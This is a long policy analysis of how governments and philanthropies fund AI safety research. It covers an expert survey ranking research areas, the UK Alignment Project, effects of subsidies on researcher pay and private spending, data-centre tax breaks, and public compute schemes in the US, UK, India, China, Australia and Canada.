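### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

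A completely open call is unlikely to draw new people into a field that has too few. A cryptographer who can propose anything will probably propose cryptography. To get safety research from her, the funder has to make it attractive enough for her to leave work in which she already has a reputation, collaborators and half-finished papers.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers estimated how much funding it takes to get scientists to change what they study. He could measure this because NIH lets scientists propose their own topics but also invites applications on particular subjects. Even a small change of direction took a substantial amount of funding. That seems to favour open calls, since a funder that names a topic has to pay people to move away from what they know best. But the scientists who pursued the targeted grants also tended to be more productive, which may have more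 than made up for the extra cost.

How hard it is for scientists to switch topics also depends on how closely the new topic fits their current work. An official might announce a £500,000 grant for "interpretability" and get a proposal from a neuroscientist who would need two years to retrain. If the official had asked for any method of detecting deception, the neuroscientist might have been able to use her existing experiments on how people conceal what they know. Naming the problem but not the technique lets applicants choose a method close to their own field, which they know far better than the official does.

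### What safety experts would fund

A funder that wants to name topics can ask experts which ones to choose. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, did this for 105 areas of AI reliability and security research. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. About half were academics, most of the others worked in industry or for non-profit organisations, and only one gave the government as their main affiliation. The respondents chose the fields they knew and rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements:

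- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to give each area a "promise" score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas with too few ratings, including everything on privacy and fairness, and ranked the other 76. Most of the top-ranked areas involved forecasting and testing dangerous capabilities or monitoring AI agents. Theoretical work on how neural networks learn came last.

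These rankings are fragile. The top area, predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow, got a perfect 5 for importance from only three people. Eight of the top fifteen areas had four or fewer raters on each question. The official dividing £10 million between interpretability and control would find that "validating and applying interpretability methods" scored 17.5 and "control mechanisms for untrusted models" scored 17. Only four people rated control, and if one of them had given it one more point for tractability, it would have scored 18 and ranked above interpretability.

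The survey also shows that "interpretability" is too broad to fund as a single category. "Feature and circuit analysis", the attempt to work out what individual parts of a model compute, scored only 10.9. An official who averaged that score with the applied work's would get a figure that described neither kind of research.

Experts disagreed far more about some areas than others. O'Brien and colleagues report the variance of the ratings (the standard deviation squared), which would be about 2 if people had picked scores from 1 to 5 at random. Three areas exceeded that on both importance and tractability: feature and circuit analysis, data centre security, and building AI systems whose properties people can verify. The last of these had 12 raters, and its variance was 2.6 for importance and 3.0 for tractability, which suggests that some experts gave scores close to 1 and others close to 5.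 A funder who looked only at its average tractability of 3.3 would miss the most useful information, that some specialists consider the work very promising and others think the money would be wasted.

Guthrie and colleagues mention proposals to treat such disagreement as a sign of high-risk work with high potential. That would be a good reason to give a divisive area a small amount of funding instead of excluding it because of its average score.

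Respondents did agree about other areas. Sixteen people rated methods for detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities in a model, and their ratings averaged above 4 on both questions, with variances of only 0.4 and 0.2. Ratings of agent monitoring and of evaluation methods were also close together. A funder could name these topics with some confidence that specialists would approve. But tractability was defined in terms of measurable progress within two years, which favours these topics because research on measurement is well placed to provide it. The respondents were also rating fields they had chosen as their own. All but one found at least one area both important and tractable, which is about what one would expect if people tend to believe in their own work.

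The survey is more useful for showing where $10 million would be too little. Experts rated access control, which limits who can use or alter a model, 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Several other kinds of security work had a similar gap. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, multi-year programmes for this work.

### The Alignment Project's broad call

The UK's Alignment Project falls between the Air Force's two designs. The AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with a research agenda that set out the overall problem and many possible approaches, from complexity theory and game theory to interpretability and cognitive science. Researchers then proposed their own projects. The institute offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million and access to computing, and it appointed outside experts as advisers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

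This design seems sensible. The Air Force and Department of Energy results favour broad topics over narrow ones, and Myers's work suggests that people from other fields need an incentive to move. An agenda that lists safety problems resembling game theory also makes it easier for a game theorist to move. But an agenda can't include an approach that nobody has thought of yet.

Even if the institute had spent the whole £27 million on the 60 projects in the first round, they would have received only £450,000 each on average. The £27 million would pay for only three or four of the $10 million investments that O'Brien and colleagues asked about. Dividing the money among many projects is reasonable if nobody knows which approach will work, and Arrow recommended variety at that stage. But small grants are a poor way to fund access control or other security engineering, which experts thought would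 need more than $10 million for a single area.

### Carrying the evidence over to AI safety

Ranking good proposals is probably even harder in AI safety than at NIH. Biomedical reviewers can't do it reliably even though they share long-established standards of evidence, and safety reviewers don't agree on what success would look like. But a new field may attract proposals of very uneven quality, and reviewers are better at spotting weak proposals than at choosing between strong ones. A safety fund might therefore get more from its reviewers than NIH does, mainly by having them reject weak proposals.

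The Air Force's effect sizes don't carry over to AI safety, because they depend on a customer with a huge budget. The closest equivalent would be a developer that adopts a new method, or a government institute that uses it to test models. Funders should count such adoptions, since they show that somebody with practical knowledge found the work useful. But a developer has more reason to adopt a method that improves its product than one that shows the product is unsafe to sell. A project that proves a popular safety method doesn't work may lead to no adoptions, even though it could be the most valuable project in the funding round.

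A fund can learn something about its own choices without measuring whether the research succeeded. The Alignment Project could have two panels judge the same proposals independently and count how many projects both would fund. If each panel chose 60 out of 400 at random, they would agree on about nine. An overlap of 50 would mean that the choices depended mostly on the proposals, though both panels could still be wrong. If they agreed on only 12, most of the winners would owe their grants to the panel they happened to get. The institute would have the result within weeks, long before anyone could tell whether the research had made AI safer.

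## How much of a subsidy buys extra research?

A funder can pick an excellent team and still add very little research. The money may raise the pay of people who would have done the work anyway, replace money that someone else would have spent, or go to companies whose main skill is applying for subsidies.

### More money for the same people

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argues that spending, the usual measure of research among governments and economists, can overstate how much extra research a subsidy buys. Most spending on research and development (R&D) is salaries, and the number of people able to do the work responds only weakly to pay, so some of the extra money goes to higher pay instead of more research. When the American government spent more on R&D, scientists' pay rose, especially in specialities close to defence, such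 as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about the study, adds that mining, civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise, which makes it more likely that government demand caused the increases.

Suppose £100 million a year pays for 1,000 safety researchers at £100,000 each. The budget then rises by 10 per cent, but only 3 per cent more people can do the work. If employers compete for them until the money is spent, 1,030 researchers share £110 million and earn about £106,800 each. About £3.2 million of the extra £10 million pays the 30 newcomers, and the other £6.8 million goes to existing researchers. Each additional researcher has therefore cost about £333,000. A report that gave only the 10 per cent rise in spending would overstate the growth in the number of researchers.

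For small changes, the growth in the budget is the growth in pay plus the growth in the number of researchers. If a 1 per cent rise in pay attracts *η* per cent more researchers, then:

*share of new money that buys extra researchers = η/(1 + η)*

Some recent estimates of *η* are very low. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) linked American inventors to the stock-market value of their patents. When the average value of patents in a field rose by 1 per cent, the number of inventors applying for patents in that field rose by 0.14 per cent. The figure was 0.17 between 1970 and 1995 and 0.07 after that. Under the formula, about 12 pence of each new pound buys extra researchers if *η* is 0.14, and less than 7 pence does if it is 0.07. These are rough guides at best, because the value of a patent isn't a salary and many researchers never patent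 anything.

Goolsbee's own correction is milder. He thinks conventional estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. A pound that seems to buy a pound's worth of extra research would then buy 67 to 77 pence's worth.

Higher pay also affects employers who get no public money. In the example, suppose a public fund employs 200 of the 1,000 researchers, and universities and charities with fixed budgets employ the other 800. If the fund gets all of the extra £10 million, it can employ 281 people at the new rate of pay, while the others can afford only 749. The fund would report 81 new researchers, but 51 of them would have moved from the other employers, so the field would have gained 30.

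Some of the money that goes into pay is still well spent. A safety researcher who gets a rise may turn down a job building more capable models, in which case the rise has bought safety research even though nobody new has joined the field. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026), a review of some twenty years of studies, describes another case, in which American energy grants to small firms raised the earnings of existing staff, mostly those who had been there longest. The firms had been short of cash and had paid these people less than their work was worth, so the higher earnings partly made up for past underpayment.

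### Are safety researchers and chips scarce now?

Experienced safety researchers do seem to be scarce. Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts it on track for over $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 amount. The post describes a field with more promising projects than people to work on them, and says Coefficient Giving often encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for higher salaries to compete for top talent. Goolsbee's effect would begin this way, although nobody has measured it in this field.

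One of the biggest new employers is Resolution, an alignment research non-profit originally called Sequent. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was previously chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promises pay well above what non-profits and universities normally offer, though it won't match the shares that frontier developers give their staff.

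Resolution recruited its first researchers from the institute's Alignment Team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, another safety research group. They may well get more done together, which is Resolution's argument for creating a large organisation. But hiring them didn't increase the number of safety researchers, and the institute lost people who knew the field and had run its grants. In its launch post, Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are in short supply and that its recruiting may make the shortage worse. It doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring.

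Public money could help by training more researchers. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, Romer (2001) argued that American policy had encouraged companies to hire more scientists without making sure that universities trained enough of them. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest making it easier to change fields, for example through affordable online courses and interdisciplinary research. A £450,000 grant would add little to Resolution's budget, but it could pay for several years of training for people Resolution would not yet hire. However, training takes time, which matters a great deal to anyone who expects dangerous systems within two or three years.

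AI might ease the shortage. Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that do part of the research, and $52 million of its grant depends on how many people it hires and how much compute it needs. If machines can do more of the work, a funder can buy more research without bidding up salaries. But Resolution thinks current models have less judgement than the best human researchers about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, so those researchers would remain scarce and might become even more valuable.

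A public safety fund can raise the pay of a few hundred specialists, but it can hardly affect the price of chips when the big technology companies are spending $750 billion a year. If chip makers can't quickly increase production, the fund buys chips that somebody else would have used. Total computing power stays the same, but some of it moves from commercial work to research, which may be what the fund wanted.

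If chip production is fixed, a tax break for everyone who buys chips can push up prices. Buyers who save 6 per cent in tax can offer more, so chip makers can keep part of the saving by charging more. Most of the apparent increase in research would then reflect higher chip prices rather than more research.

### What grants do to private money

Public money crowds out private money if companies or donors spend less because the state is spending more. It crowds in private money if they spend more as a result, for instance because a grant lets a young company build a prototype that convinces an investor.

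The American energy grants provide good evidence of crowding in. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) compared companies ranked just above and just below the cut-off for a US Department of Energy grant, a method Howell and her colleagues later used for the Air Force. A first-stage award roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), found that an award raised this chance from 10 to 19 per cent. First-stage awards were usually about $150,000, so the department spent roughly $1.7 million for each additional company that attracted an investor. Awards also increased patents and revenue, and the effects were stronger for companies short of money.

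*Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her work for the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the second-stage awards of $1 million had no measurable effect apart from a small one on patents. Almost 40 per cent of first-stage winners had not applied for one, and companies with venture capital were especially likely not to apply. The rules excluded companies that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors, which discouraged many of the companies that had succeeded after a first-stage award. Howell also found signs that the awards displaced private investment at larger firms that won many of them, a pattern shared by the Air Force's repeat winners.

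Companies can also respond to public research they had no part in. A drug company might abandon a project because a university is already working on it, or start one because the university has found something useful. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, measured the balance between these effects for NIH grants.

Proposals just above and just below NIH's funding line are almost equally good, so a research area can get extra funding by luck. Cell signalling in cancer, for example, might have ten proposals near the line. If luck alone decided, about five would get funding. If seven do, the area has received a small windfall that has little to do with how promising it is. Azoulay and colleagues compared areas that had such windfalls with areas that didn't, and counted later patents by drug and biotechnology companies. They included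 patents on related subjects that didn't cite NIH research. If companies had dropped projects because of the public money, the total would have fallen.

An extra $10 million of NIH funding raised the total number of company patents by 2.7. Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, so a funder that looked only for results on that disease would have missed them.

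*Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, by Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan, finds something similar for the energy grants. For every patent by a company that received a grant, other inventors produced three more, and 40 per cent of these spillovers went abroad. Spillovers of this size are usually a strong argument for public funding. In AI, though, some of them would help people make models more capable, so counting everything that followed from a safety grant would not show whether the grant had improved safety.

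Most other studies also find that public money adds to private spending. Fornaro cites an earlier survey in which about 60 per cent of studies found crowding in, while the rest found crowding out or no clear effect. Some estimates are large. *Crowding in or crowding out?* (Bajgar and Srholec, 2025) examined a Czech programme that also had a cut-off. According to a summary of the study, each crown of subsidy to small and medium-sized firms was associated with about 2.5 crowns of additional R&D.

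But journals may prefer to publish positive results. Fornaro describes an analysis of 52 studies that tried to allow for this. It still found no sign that subsidies reduced private R&D, but they increased it only weakly. That is probably the best single summary for someone planning a budget. Public money usually doesn't displace private spending, but planners shouldn't count on it to attract an equal amount.

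Nearly all these studies measure spending, so Goolsbee's objection applies to them too. If £1 of subsidy raises total R&D spending by £1.20, the result will count as crowding in. But if rising pay makes that estimate 30 to 50 per cent too high, the £1 has bought only 80 to 92 pence's worth of extra research.

How much extra research a subsidy buys depends heavily on its form. Suppose a developer raises its safety spending from £50 million to £55 million. A 20 per cent tax credit on all of its spending costs the government £11 million, more than twice the increase. The same credit on the increase alone costs £1 million. A comparison of countries by Fornaro and Heli Koski found that credits on the increase did most to raise R&D spending. Under either kind of credit, companies can still relabel ordinary expenses as research, and a study of Chinese firms found that this relabelling had increased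 significantly.

Grants avoid some of this waste but have drawbacks too. A 2026 study of Finland, which Fornaro also reviews, concluded that direct R&D subsidies reduced welfare because applying for them was so costly. It concluded that tax credits increased welfare by reaching more firms, although they cost the government more. Tullock's bidding contest gives us reason to expect this kind of problem with grants.

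Overall, subsidies buy the most extra research from small, young companies that lack money. Frontier developers, by contrast, can raise billions from investors and already plan to do some safety research. The evidence gives a government good reason to start with university teams and new organisations, though it doesn't prove that a subsidy to frontier developers would be wasted, because few of these studies cover such firms.

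### When private donors outspend the state

AI safety now has a private funder that is much bigger than most public ones. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is roughly four times the size of the UK's whole Alignment Project fund. The two funders also work very differently:

| | Alignment Project | Grant to Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Money | over £27m | $108m, plus $52m with conditions |
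| Recipients | 60 projects in the first round | one organisation, which can pass some of it on |
| Time to decide | about seven months from launch to first awards | six weeks from first conversation to confirmation |
| Funders | government, companies and charities | Coefficient Giving alone, at first |

Coefficient Giving now requires fewer people to actively approve a grant, typically only the grantmaker who investigated it and one other person. This gives the choice to whoever knows most about the applicant, as Hayek would have recommended, and saves applicants a lot of paperwork. But a mistake by two people can cost a lot of money.

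A public fund might easily pay for a project that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have supported. The effect of the public money then depends on what Coefficient Giving does with the money it saves. The company says it turns down many proposals, even good ones, so the savings could go to another good project. But it also says staff time is its main constraint. If it has more money than its staff have time to allocate, the savings may go unspent for a while. A public fund would then add most by finding and assessing applicants whom Coefficient Giving has not had time to consider.

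The growth of private funding weakens the case for using public money to fill a shortage of cash, but strengthens the case for using it to provide a second opinion on what to fund. A field in which one donor commits over $1 billion in a year has less variety than sceptics of public funding suggest when they argue that many philanthropists will make many different guesses. Researchers who disagree with Coefficient Giving about what matters need another funder to approach. A public fund that consulted the same advisers and backed the same organisations would not give them a real alternative.

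### Tax breaks that outgrew their estimates

The largest public subsidies for computing in the United States are unrelated to safety. More than 35 states exempt data centres from sales tax on equipment such as servers and chips, or offer similar benefits, according to *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. The exemption is worth a lot to operators because the tax is often 6 or 7 per cent and they replace the equipment every few years.

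Data center tax breaks have cost far more than legislators expected in Texas and Virginia. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) and The Texas Tribune (2026) each compare a 2023 Texas forecast with a 2025 revision. For Virginia, Sowers's *Data centers under fire* quotes a state senator's account of the original 2010 estimate, and Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) gives a recent figure.

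| State | Earlier estimate | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2025 | about $130m | over $1bn | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Texas, 2027–28 budget | about $180m | over $3bn | The Texas Tribune |
| Ohio | less than a tenth of the later figure | over $1.5bn in 2025 | Hindustan Times |
| Virginia | $1.5m a year on average | $1.6bn in the latest fiscal year | Sowers; Bloomberg Government |

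The Texas figures are the most informative because each pair covers the same period. The Virginia figures are many years apart, so the difference between them reflects both a poor forecast and the industry's growth. The forecasters had little chance of being accurate in either state, because the early laws were written for data centres that ran websites and streaming services. Nobody consulted in 2010 could have told Virginia how many chips AI companies would want in 2025.

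A tax exemption lets companies decide what to buy and where to build, but unless it has a ceiling, it also lets them decide how much the state will spend. The Alignment Project's budget limits its spending, even if it chooses its 60 projects badly.

Even simple conditions on subsidies have been hard to enforce. To qualify for Texas's sales tax exemption, a data centre must invest at least $200 million over five years and create 20 well-paid jobs. Auditors have checked 20 of the 138 approved sites and found six that did not meet the law's requirements, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*. Checking whether a developer has done useful safety research would be much harder than counting jobs.

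### How much would have come anyway

We can learn little about a tax exemption's value from its cost unless we also know what it changed. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that Virginia's legislative audit commission found that data centres saved $928.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, and that each dollar of lost revenue brought back about 48 cents in other revenue. The net cost was therefore about $480 million. Residents also gained wages and business that don't appear in the state's accounts, so the exemption could be worthwhile even though it didn't pay for itself.

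Official estimates of how much extra investment tax exemptions attract vary widely. The same Virginia commission estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the investment by exempt companies would not have come to the state without the exemption. State auditors in Georgia have reported that about 70 per cent of data-centre investment there would have come anyway. A 6 per cent exemption on $1 billion of equipment costs the state $60 million. On Virginia's estimate, that attracts $900 million of extra investment at less than 7 cents per extra dollar, while on Georgia's it attracts $300 million at 20 cents. Both estimates could be right, since the states differ, but nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the tax break, and the companies have no reason to admit that they would have come anyway.

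Defenders of the exemptions have two good arguments. The first is that industry executives say the tax helps determine where a data centre goes, and Ohio became one of the leading locations after it introduced its exemption. The second is fairness between industries, since states often exempt the machines that factories buy so that the same product isn't taxed several times on its way to the customer. If a server is a machine for producing computing services, taxing it could be a mistake, and much of the "cost" in the table would then be money that the state should not have expected to collect.

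The first argument is true for a single state but much weaker for the country. A data centre that Ohio wins from Indiana brings investment to Ohio but doesn't raise the national total. Once more than 35 states offer a tax break, each one may be paying mainly to avoid a disadvantage. The second argument is reasonable, but it would justify the exemption even if the exemption attracted no investment, so it doesn't support the claims about jobs that legislators have often attached to it. Like a voucher without conditions, an exemption also makes all AI work cheaper, whether or not it serves safety.

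### Asking for favours

Companies lobby hard for these exemptions. Isthmus' *How Wisconsin's data center tax break came to be* reports that when Wisconsin considered one in 2023, 15 organisations, including Microsoft, electricity companies and a technology association, hired 59 lobbyists to support it. The exemption passed as one of 14 items in a last-minute budget amendment, and the official summary gave its future cost as "unknown". Legislators who don't know what an exemption will cost are poorly placed to resist organisations that know how much they would gain from it, though lobbying doesn't show that a policy is bad.

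AI companies have also asked for federal support. In a letter in October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, makers of AI servers and suppliers of electricity grid equipment. It also recommended grants, loans and loan guarantees to help manufacturers expand. By the time newspapers widely reported the letter in November, guarantees had already become politically embarrassing. OpenAI's finance chief had spoken of a government "backstop" for the company's borrowing and then withdrawn the remark. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout.

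A loan guarantee appeals to both the borrower and the government. If it lowers the interest rate on a $10 billion loan from 8 to 5 per cent, the borrower saves $300 million a year. The government pays nothing unless the borrower defaults, but then it may owe billions. Legislators who could not predict the cost of a sales-tax exemption would find the cost of a guarantee even harder to estimate.

The companies had already received a tax break that was open to other industries too. The 2025 tax law again lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the year of purchase, instead of over several years. At a 21 per cent tax rate, deducting $1 billion of chips saves $210 million either way, but getting the saving at once rather than in five equal yearly parts is worth about $26 million if money earns 7 per cent a year. This is less than half of what a 6 per cent sales-tax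 exemption would save on the same chips, but the deduction is available in every state.

Legislatures can also withdraw or offset these tax breaks. In 2024, New Jersey's Senate unanimously approved a tax credit for data centres worth half a billion dollars, then voted 35 to 4 in 2026 to cancel the $250 million that remained. In Texas, 23 of the 31 current and incoming senators have signed a bill to repeal the state's exemption. Virginia kept its exemption but introduced a tax on the electricity that data centres use. So voters can correct an expensive mistake once they notice it, although by then the companies have kept several years of savings. Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost* reports a proposal in Washington State to forbid public agencies from signing secrecy agreements about data-centre projects, which would address part of the information problem.

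### Company money in public safety funds

A company can also gain influence by giving money to the government. The UK launched the £15 million Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered free cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The government invited companies to contribute research grants, computing or venture funding for start-ups. OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the current fund.

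There are good reasons to accept company contributions. The fund can support more projects, developers have models and machines that outside researchers need, and it seems fair that companies should help pay for research on the risks they create. But the contributions may not increase total research funding, since OpenAI, for example, might otherwise have given its £5.6 million directly to university researchers. Cloud credits are also easy to overvalue. Credits with a list price of £1 million may cost the provider much less, particularly if it has spare machines, and researchers who build their tools on one company's system may become its customers when the credits run out.

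The more serious worry is that company money affects which questions people ask. Even if no one at OpenAI interferes, an official who hopes that a company will contribute again may hesitate to fund a project designed to show that the company's main safety method doesn't work, and a researcher who expects this may never propose it.

The fund's structure provides some protection. A government institute runs it, outside experts advise it, and several companies contribute, so none of them can threaten to withdraw most of the money. Stronger safeguards would keep contributors out of project selection, deny them any right to delay or approve publications, and stop their employees from reviewing proposals about their own products. Collecting several years of contributions in advance would also help, because a company that has already paid can't punish the fund for an unwelcome result.

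Private funding has the same conflict of interest. Resolution chose to stay independent of the developers partly so that it could speak out loudly if it finds alignment harder than they hope. Yet it expects a wave of donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public, and it may need developers' permission to study their newest models. Donors who own shares in a developer would lose money if research showed that its products were too dangerous to sell. A government that funds research from general taxation has less at stake in any one company, and could reserve part of its budget for work that developers and their shareholders would rather not fund.

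## Can subsidised compute be steered to safety work?

Governments often give researchers computing time instead of money, or along with it. Computing time avoids one kind of waste, since a university can't use it to pay the same people more. But the same chips can train a more capable model or test whether an existing one is deceptive, and a funder usually has only a few pages of text to judge which use it is funding.

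### Peer review and donated credits in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) accepts proposals of up to three pages year-round. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), at least two reviewers judge each proposal on its method, the team's experience, its need for computing resources and its fit with NAIRR's focus areas. A committee then matches successful proposals to particular machines or credits. Applicants must work in the United States, and some companies qualify.

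The National Science Foundation (NSF) reported in September 2026 that NAIRR had supported over 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) says it has supported about 900 research teams and educators. NSF is now paying $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, for a centre to run NAIRR, covering coordination and user support. NAIRR still has no permanent legal status, although MeriTalk reports that senators reintroduced a bill this year to give it one.

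The closest figures to a success rate come from *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025), which reports more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025. That would put the approval rate at about 58 per cent at most, but some of the other requests may still have been under review.

Companies own much of what NAIRR allocates. Davies and Vipra put the federal contribution to the pilot at $30 million and the private contribution at $80 million. Companies can also stop contributing. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause". The federally funded machines on the same list had a total of 1,360 H100s or closely related chips, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that NAIRR users could use only part of some machines.

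The committee that matches projects to machines includes a representative of every supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic both supply access to their models, so a team that wants to show that one of those models behaves deceptively may have to let its developer see the plan. Applicants can ask for their applications to be hidden from the companies, but only if they request government-funded resources alone. This protects a team studying a freely available model on a university machine, but not a team that needs a company's own model.

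### Official priorities in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of public supercomputers. Its *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU hours on one of them, Isambard-AI, to researchers and developers in universities, companies and public bodies. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, so the call could support at most 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest.

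Officials leave many of the choices within the call to others, though they make the final decision. Applicants review up to five of one another's proposals, in separate pools meant to stop them marking down rivals. The scores sort proposals into three tiers, with a partial lottery where there isn't enough computing for everyone in a tier. But officials chose the topics before anyone applied: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. AI safety is not on the list, so a safety team might get in under "AI for scientific discovery", which covers new algorithms and software tools, but it would have to present its work as something else.

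Other AIRR routes serve different users. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers up to 10,000 GPU hours for newcomers and for testing code. Start-ups can get up to a million GPU hours each through Sovereign AI, a government programme that backs British AI companies. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU hours in total, equivalent to about 7,600 chips running continuously for a year. The applicants' plans included frontier models. An earlier call for university researchers, the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), also sought people "developing frontier AI capabilities".

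The UK deliberately spends some of its public compute on capability. Safety researchers have a separate route through the Alignment Project, which offers access to computing along with its grants. Keeping the two budgets apart is probably the simplest way to steer compute to safety work, since safety proposals then don't compete with proposals for fusion reactors.

### Lower prices in India and city machines in China

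India's compute vouchers work mainly through price. Nagar and Eaves describe an online marketplace for researchers, students and entrepreneurs. India is building a public capacity of more than 18,000 GPUs, according to *Two Years In* by OpenMined, a non-profit that supplies privacy software to NAIRR users. If users decide how much to buy, officials need to know less about each project, but they still have to decide who qualifies. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that India had found it hard to set those criteria and to share the computing fairly.

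Chinese cities have opened more than 30 computing centres with clusters of AI chips, according to an August 2025 count by Nagar and Eaves. Huawei and the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory lead a project to link such centres into a national grid, on which researchers could pay for computing much as they pay for electricity. Official documents name both universities and companies as intended users. Some of the public money has supported capabilities work, since Huawei trained some of its Pangu models on Peng Cheng's supercomputers. Because local governments fund and run some of the machines, different cities can back different users, a kind of variety that Hayek's followers favour. But a city has even less reason than a country to pay for safety research, since nearly all the benefit goes to people who live elsewhere.

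| Programme | Size | Who may use it | Who decides | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | over 800 projects since 2024 | US-based researchers and educators, some companies | reviewers, then a committee that includes suppliers | no official figure |
| AIRR open access call (UK) | up to 8m GPU hours | UK researchers, companies and public bodies | officials choose the topics; applicants review each other | no figure |
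| IndiaAI mission | over 18,000 GPUs planned or built | researchers, students and entrepreneurs | officials set eligibility; users decide what to buy | no figure |
| Chinese city centres | over 30 centres | universities and companies | varies between cities | no figure |

### What share goes to safety research

None of the four programmes appears to publish the share of its computing that goes to safety research. NAIRR lists every award on its website, so an outsider could estimate its share by adding up the allocations of the safety projects, but the result would depend heavily on which projects were counted as safety research. One project that the National Science Foundation highlights tests whether AI coding assistants can be manipulated into inserting hidden malicious code, which most people would count. Another, KnotGym, tests how well AI systems untie knots in a simulated rope. Like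 a lot of safety research, it evaluates what models can do, but its purpose is to guide advances in robotics.

NAIRR's stated priorities have moved away from safety. The first NAIRR Pilot call emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". A later or parallel list, in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, includes AI safety, reliability, security and privacy as one of five subject areas, alongside cancer treatment and farming. By January 2026, the word "safety" no longer appeared in the six focus areas, the first of which covered AI methods that enable scientific discovery and "improve AI interpretability, security and trust". A team working on AI control could still apply, but reviewers would have to interpret "security and trust" broadly to include its work.

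Stated priorities are only loosely connected to which projects get computing time. Even under the original emphasis on safety, the first 35 projects ranged from language-model safety to aquatic science and agricultural pests, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. Suppliers also attract projects that fit what they offer. OpenMined says that the overwhelming majority of the proposals it receives involve healthcare data, which its privacy software suits.

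Schemes publish little about what happens after an award. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public documents of ten schemes that give academics access to AI models or computing, including NAIRR and several run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Seven published no measure of use or results, and six didn't publish how long access lasted. Lavinda had AI models code the documents in two independent passes. Both passes produced these totals, but they agreed only moderately about which schemes measured success.

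An award may not even lead to use. Lavinda received a 25-seat AI workspace for her laboratory and, as her university's policy required, asked whether her team could use it. Eighteen days later, she had only an automated receipt. The supplier could still count 25 seats as given to science, so a count of awards gives a funder little information, though one case doesn't show how common this problem is. Lavinda suggests tracking how many awards people use, how soon they start and whether they continue. A safety funder would also have to ask what people used the awards for.

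### When demand outgrows the reviewers

When demand for computing far exceeds what a review system expected, the share of applications it accepts can fall sharply. Garland reports in *While AI Data Centres Boom, Public Research Hits a Wall* that Australia's national scheme for allotting supercomputer time used to accept 70 to 80 per cent of applications, but accepted only around 45 per cent for 2026. The 245 applications sought more than 2.2 billion hours, nearly three times what the two machines could provide.

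The scheme could have accepted more projects and given each less. The average request was about 9 million hours, and supply was roughly 750 million. At the 45 per cent acceptance rate, about 110 projects could have had 6.8 million hours each. At the old acceptance rate, about 184 projects would have had 4.1 million each, less than half the average request. Garland reports that successful groups tended to receive larger allocations than before, so most of the cut fell on rejected applicants.

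Canada has done the opposite with ordinary processors. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) scales each award by the proposal's score and the size of the request. In 2025, only proposals that scored below 2.1 out of 5 received nothing, and the average score was 3.9. Demand was lower than supply that year, so this was an easier test than Australia faced. Scaling also works better for some experiments than others. A team testing a monitor can still learn something from half as many tasks, but a team that needs 100,000 hours to train a deliberately deceptive model may learn nothing with 50,000.

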